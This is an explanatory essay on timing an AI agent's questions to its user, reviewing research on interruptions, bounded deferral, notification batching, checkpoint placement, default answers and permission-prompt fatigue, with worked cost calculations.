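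Pu and colleagues built Sidecar to give people a reason to stay while an agent works. It adds a second chat beside the agent's own, which can read what the agent is doing but can't change it. The second chat lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. People can also use it to prepare their next request. Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building small web applications.

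| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The participants were more focused but found the work more demanding. They put some of the extra effort into the task itself and some into interpreting suggestions, especially those that were about steps too far ahead or came in quick succession. A person who spends a two-minute wait checking messages may be using the time poorly, but may also be getting their only rest between requests.

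Six people noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. In the accountant's case, a line reading "using calendar quarters" would let her correct the report before the agent had built much on the mistake, even if the agent didn't recognise that it should ask. But the list would help only while she was looking at it, so she would miss the line if she were writing her memo in another window.

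Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the videos or applications were better, and five participants said novelty contributed to their interest. Each person also had only one assigned task at a time. The study therefore can't show whether people get more done by staying with one agent through a short wait or by starting another.

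## Should an agent's questions be put at once, held back or sent in batches?

When an agent has a question worth asking, the software that delivers it can send it immediately, let the accountant choose when to open it (negotiated delivery), hold it until she seems free (mediated) or save it for a fixed time (scheduled). McFarlane compared all four methods in one experiment in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002).

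### A game with four kinds of interruption

Thirty-six people, most of them engineering students, played a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy. The player moved a pair of stretcher-bearers to bounce each diplomat three times, and lost any they missed. Every few seconds, a task arrived that involved matching coloured shapes. While the player worked on a matching task, it covered the game, which kept running. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 diplomats and 80 matching tasks.

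With immediate delivery, a matching task covered the game as soon as it arrived. With negotiated delivery, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds, and the player decided when to open the task. With mediated delivery, the software counted the diplomats in the air and held tasks back while there were many. With scheduled delivery, it released all waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
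|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest matching errors | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Prompt completion of matching tasks | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
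| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

No method was best on every measure because players had to divide their time between the two tasks. Players who could postpone a matching task chose good moments for it, but they finished it later and left more tasks undone. McFarlane recommends negotiated delivery unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case immediate delivery is better.

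The scheduled method probably did so badly because the game never paused. About seven matching tasks piled up in each 25-second interval, and the player had to clear them all before returning to the game. A diplomat needed all three bounces within 14 seconds, so the player could miss bounces during even a short absence. The accountant's memo doesn't change while she answers questions, so this result is only weak evidence against sending her questions in batches.

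The matching errors are more relevant to her. Players answered the interrupting task least accurately when it was forced onto the screen. If the same holds for an agent's questions, she may answer faster but less accurately when a question opens in a window over the memo.

Seventeen players liked negotiated delivery best, seven preferred mediated, six immediate and five scheduled. Five players ranked negotiated delivery last. How players rated their own skill at handling interruptions didn't predict how well they played, but they tended to save more diplomats with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let the accountant choose the setting herself.

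McFarlane also noticed, but did not test statistically, that some players in the negotiated condition did matching tasks one at a time during gaps in the game, while others made their own batches by letting the tasks queue up and then doing them all together.

### Holding a question until the person is free

The weakness of negotiated delivery for delegated work is that the accountant may never open the list. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, studies bounded deferral, which limits the wait. The software holds a message while the person is busy and delivers it when she becomes free or when a time limit passes, whichever comes first.

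The method works well if busy spells are short, so the researchers measured them in the logs of 113 colleagues at Microsoft. Each colleague had written rules for when they counted as busy, based on the program in use and whether anyone was talking near the computer. Over three working days, the logs contained 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. Most ended within one or two minutes.

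Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of a spell as an upper bound on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through. That is true of any single spell but not of the average. A message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, just as a person who turns up at a bus stop at random is more likely to arrive in a long gap between buses. With their average of 43 seconds and standard deviation of 52, the expected wait is

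(43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds

That is still under a minute, so the correction doesn't weaken the case for the method much.

The researchers then took two colleagues' email for one working week and calculated how many alerts would have reached them while they were busy. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number from 20 to 4 for one colleague and from 80 to none for the other. These figures were calculated from logs, and neither person worked with the delays that week. They show that busy spells usually end quickly, but not whether either person would have got more done.

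A person counted as "free" whenever none of her rules applied, so someone who glanced at another window while adding up figures in her head might have counted as free. The breakpoints that Iqbal and Bailey's observers marked were two to seven minutes apart on average, so an agent that waited for one would need a limit longer than four minutes.

### How long should the limit be?

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derive the best limit from three quantities. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the loss from delivering the message t minutes late, and λ the chance per minute that she becomes free. The software should keep holding the message as long as

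f′(t) < λc

The left side is the loss from each extra minute of delay. The right side is the expected gain from that minute, because with probability λ she becomes free and the software avoids the cost c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the accountant needs six minutes to recover from an interruption and will be busy for another ten minutes on average. Then λ is 0.1 per minute and λc is 0.6 minutes per minute. The agent has ten minutes of work that doesn't depend on her answer, so delay does no harm at first. After that the agent builds on a guess, and each minute of its work could add a minute of repairs for her. The harm from each minute of delay is therefore 0 for the first ten minutes, which is below λc, and then up to 1, which is above it. The software should hold the question for ten minutes and then deliver it even if she is still busy.

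The exception is when the agent has less than about nine minutes of dependent work left at that point, because the repairs she can expect would then take less time than the six minutes an interruption would take. In that case the software should keep waiting until she is free, however long that is. Achloptas and Horvitz allow for this by comparing the loss from using the limit with the loss from waiting indefinitely. If the loss climbs steeply from the first minute, as with a warning about an email that is about to go out, the software should skip the comparison and deliver the message at once.

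The formula assumes that λ stays the same however long she has been busy. If so, the standard deviation of the busy spells would equal their average, but in the Microsoft logs it was about a fifth larger. This suggests that someone who has already been busy for several minutes is less likely than average to be free in the next minute, which makes a time limit more useful.

### What happens when messages come in batches

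Most of the evidence on batching comes from studies of phones and email. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues ran a two-week trial with 237 smartphone users in India for *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. An app delivered their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. The ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
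|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Stress | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Anxiety | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Average number of phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day were less stressed and felt more productive than those who got them as usual, but they worried more about missing something. (The abstract lists lower productivity as an effect, but the averages show the opposite.) Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other reliable benefit. People who got no notifications were more anxious and no more attentive.

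These effects are less certain than they appear in the table. Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on 28 measures without adjusting for the number of tests, and nearly all the measures were participants' own ratings. Another 108 people started the study but completed too few surveys to be included.

The batches that helped people were six hours apart during the day, so an agent's question that came up at 10 a.m. would wait until 3 p.m. If the agent could do nothing in the meantime, it would lose most of the working day. Hourly batches would delay the agent less, but they did little for the people who received them.

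Limiting how often people check email had similar but smaller effects. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another. Participants reported checking about five times a day in the limited week and 13 times in the other. Average daily stress, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.46 with limited checking and 1.55 without limits. Looking back on each whole week, participants rated the two equally stressful, and they felt no more productive when they limited checking.

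Kushlev and Dunn call their study exploratory and note that, with so many measures, the effect on stress could be due to chance. They also recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom over when to check it. An accountant whose manager expects replies within minutes might find checking three times a day more stressful than checking often.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. In a preregistered trial with 205 people, turning notifications off for a week didn't change how often they checked their phones or how productive or in control they felt, which roughly fits the last column of the table above. In *Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption*, Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) tracked 40 office workers for 12 working days with computer logs, body sensors and daily surveys. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022) cite that study in *For whom and under what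 circumstances does email message batching work?* when they call the evidence on email batching mixed. Tracking can't show what batching causes, because people with calmer jobs may find it easier to keep their inbox closed.

Participants in these studies did not delay their own work by leaving a message unread, but the accountant does if her agent has stopped. The studies are therefore some guide to her likely mood, but they offer very little evidence about when the report will be finished.

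### Spacing the checks on a long task

An agent can also plan its interruptions by pausing at chosen points for the person to check its work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on.

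The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for placing the checks. Suppose the person last checked after step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the job is

T(i, j) = check + P × V(j) + Σ e(m) × [inspect + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right. V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the job once the person has approved step j. The sum runs over each step m that could be the first wrong one, and e(m) is the chance that m is the first wrong step. If it is, the person inspects the steps up to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. If every step is right 90% of the time, for example, the chance that the third is the first to go wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. A program starts from the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the set of checks with the shortest total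 expected time.

In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used, each of the eight steps took the agent about 20 seconds. If it made a mistake at step 2 and the person noticed only at the end, the agent had to spend about 140 seconds redoing seven steps. A check after step 4 would cut that to three steps and about 60 seconds. Frequent checks are worthwhile when steps often fail or take long to redo, but wasteful when the checks themselves take long.

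Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents on three tasks: shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. They supervised each task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

| | Change in time with checks along the way |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% (229 seconds instead of 265) |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
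| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81%) preferred checks along the way, and seven preferred a single check at the end. The average check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to think about.

Every trial in the timing comparison contained an error. By the researchers' estimates of the agents' reliability, about a third of real runs would contain none, and in those the extra checks would only add time. But if each step is equally likely to fail, first errors tend to come early, where the checks help most. The study also compared the model only with a single check at the end, so people may have liked having some checks along the way and might have been just as happy with one every four steps.

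The more serious problem with applying this result to the accountant is that participants had nothing else to do. They sat and watched the agent, so a check took them a few seconds. The checks saved 36 seconds per task, so she would lose time overall if each one pulled her away from her memo for even a minute or two.

She could still use the model by counting that time as part of each check, which would result in fewer checks, further apart. More accurate agents would have the same effect. The simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of their steps right. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 16-step task without a mistake in 85% of runs, compared with 31% of runs for an agent that gets 93% right.

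### Default answers, and what silence can mean

An agent can include a default answer with its question, such as "I'll leave the northern region out and add a note, unless you tell me otherwise by 3 p.m." If the accountant agrees, she doesn't have to reply, and if she is away, the agent can still go ahead. The message still interrupts her if it opens over her memo, so a default helps her most when the question waits in a list.

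The trouble is that she may be silent because she agrees, because she hasn't decided or because she never saw the message. Let p be the chance that the default is right, and s the chance that she would see a wrong default in time and object. If she stays silent whenever she agrees, the chance that the default is right after the deadline passes in silence is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

With an 80% chance at the start, the result depends heavily on whether she was there to object:

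| Chance that she would have objected to a wrong default in time | Chance that the default is right, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% (she is at lunch) | 80% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |

An agent can't infer anything from a user's silence while she is at lunch. A deadline for her reply should therefore count only the time she is at her desk, or at least start when the software has shown her the question.

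Even 98% is enough only for choices she can change later, such as which regions go into a draft. For opening the payroll folder or emailing the managers, the default has to be "no". If the deadline passes without an answer, the agent should skip that step, continue with any work that doesn't depend on it, and say in its final message what it left out.

The agent's records should also distinguish silence from a decision. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share. It requires software to be able to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout or a failure. They write that in many current systems, a refusal to decide may look the same as a timeout.

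In one of their examples, a customer-support agent proposes a credit above a company limit, so a person has to review it. The reviewer changes the amount, which takes it over a second limit and brings in another reviewer. If silence counted as approval, the company would be most likely to pay out large credits when its reviewers were too busy to check them.

For the missing region, the accountant's agent could write "no reply by 3 p.m.; the agent left the region out" rather than "approved". Later readers of the report would then know that no person had made that choice.

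### When people approve without reading

Permission prompts have the opposite problem, because the person replies but may not have read the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about people approving requests out of habit. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that this is happening, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and should be approved. A direct test would be to mix a few harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve.

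Zhou and colleagues' studies offer some indirect evidence. In 5 of the 40 trials in their first study, people checking an agent's work missed an error, although in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the larger study, participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, though agents often got that one wrong. So people's readiness to check seems to depend on how hard a task looks, which can be a poor guide to how often the agent fails at it.

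Attention runs out quickly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent asks for permission 200 times in a week, and that approving one of those requests would do serious harm.

| How the accountant handles the prompts | Her time | Does she catch the harmful one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 200 for 20 seconds each | 67 minutes | Probably |
| Clicks "yes" on all 200 after 3 seconds each | 10 minutes | Almost certainly not |
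| Gets only the 10 riskiest and reads each for 20 seconds | 3 minutes | Probably, if it is among the 10 |

The middle row is the worst of the three because she spends ten minutes and gets no protection. It also leaves a record of 200 approvals, which makes the agent's work look better supervised than it was. These times leave out the minutes she would need to return to her memo after each prompt, which would make the times in the first two rows much longer.

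The last row depends on software that can pick out the risky requests. If it ranks the harmful one eleventh, she never sees it. The software can reduce this risk by always showing her some kinds of action, such as deletions, payments and messages to people outside the company, however safe the agent judges them. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest compulsory checks on high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

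A batched list of 30 requests with an "approve all" button is quicker to get through than 30 separate windows, but it can worsen the user's habit of clicking without reading. A batch works better if it describes one decision the user can think about, such as whether the agent may read any file in the sales folder this week, and if unusual requests are sent separately.

### Six questions, one at a time or in two batches

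Whether batching saves time overall depends on what happens to the agent's work in the meantime. If n questions reach the accountant in m interruptions, the total cost in minutes of her time is

total = m × R + n × A + w × D

R is the time she takes to get back into her memo after an interruption, and A is the time she takes to read and answer one question. D is the sum of the questions' waiting times in minutes, and w is how much rework and waiting for the report each of those minutes causes her.

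Suppose six questions come up over two hours, one every 20 minutes. As before, R is six minutes and A is two; all these numbers are invented. If the software sends each question as it comes up, there is no delay and the total is 6 × 6 + 6 × 2, or 48 minutes. If it sends three after one hour and three after two, the total is 2 × 6 + 6 × 2, or 24 minutes, plus whatever is lost through delay. In each batch, one question has waited 40 minutes, one 20 and one not at all, so D is 120.

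Batching saves four returns to the memo, worth 24 minutes, and adds 120 minutes of delay. The break-even point is therefore

w = 24 / 120 = 0.2

She should get the questions in two batches if each minute of delay loses her less than 0.2 minutes (12 seconds), and one at a time if it loses her more. The loss is likely to be below that threshold when the agent has plenty of other work, but it is far above it when the agent has stopped and the accountant is waiting for its report.

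The result depends heavily on R, the quantity researchers have found hardest to determine. If she needed only six seconds to get back into her work, as in many laboratory tasks, batching would save 24 seconds in all, and losing a fifth of a second per minute of delay would cancel that saving. If she needed the 16.5 minutes that Iqbal and Horvitz measured in the second phase of recovery from an email alert, the break-even point would rise to 0.55, or 33 seconds lost per minute of delay.

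The agent also doesn't have to send all the questions together. Suppose the first of the six is whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, and a 40-minute delay in answering it would leave her with 30 minutes of repairs. She would lose only 0.05 minutes for each minute the other five are delayed.

| Delivery | Returning to the memo | Answering | Delay and rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six singly | 36 | 12 | 0 | 48 minutes |
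| Two batches of three | 12 | 12 | 34 | 58 minutes |
| Quarters at once, the rest in two batches | 18 | 12 | 4 | 34 minutes |

One urgent question makes the two batches worse than no batching, but taking that question out of them gives the lowest total of the three. Putting the other five questions into a single batch at the end would also total 34 minutes, because the extra delay would add the same six minutes that the single batch saved.

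A batch of questions may shrink as the user answers them, because one answer can make another question pointless. If she decides to drop a comparison between regions, for example, she no longer needs to choose a colour for its chart. The software should therefore put the questions that settle the most at the top and remove any that her replies make unnecessary.

### Matching the delivery to the question

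Bounded deferral and batching work well together. The software can collect questions in a list and deliver them all when the accountant is next free, or as soon as one question reaches its time limit. The limits should come from the agent's plan, because the agent can estimate when it will reach the first step that depends on each answer. A question about a late, easily changed detail can wait for hours, but a few messages should never go on the list.

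| Kind of message | Example | Delivery | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Do you want a written report or a spreadsheet?" | Immediate, and if possible before she turns to the memo | Nearly every later step depends on the answer, so delay soon turns into rework |
| Input | "The northern region's March file is missing. Leave the region out?" | Deferred until she is free or the agent reaches the regional comparison; the default can take effect if she doesn't reply | The agent can work on other regions and may find the file itself, and she can reverse the default in the draft |
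| Permission, ordinary | "May I read last year's archive?" | Batched, ideally as one request at the start that covers a clear range of actions | A stream of small prompts uses up her attention and teaches her to click "yes" |
| Permission, irreversible | "May I email this to the eleven regional managers?" | Deferred until she is free, on its own, with no time limit after which the agent may act | She has to read it properly, and silence can't authorise an action that nobody can undo |
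| Progress report | "Seven of eleven regions done" | Batched, or shown in a panel she can open when she likes | It needs no answer, so a delay costs almost nothing |
| Danger | "A script I started is deleting sales records" | Immediate, after the agent has stopped whatever it safely can | Each minute may add harm, which outweighs any loss to the memo |
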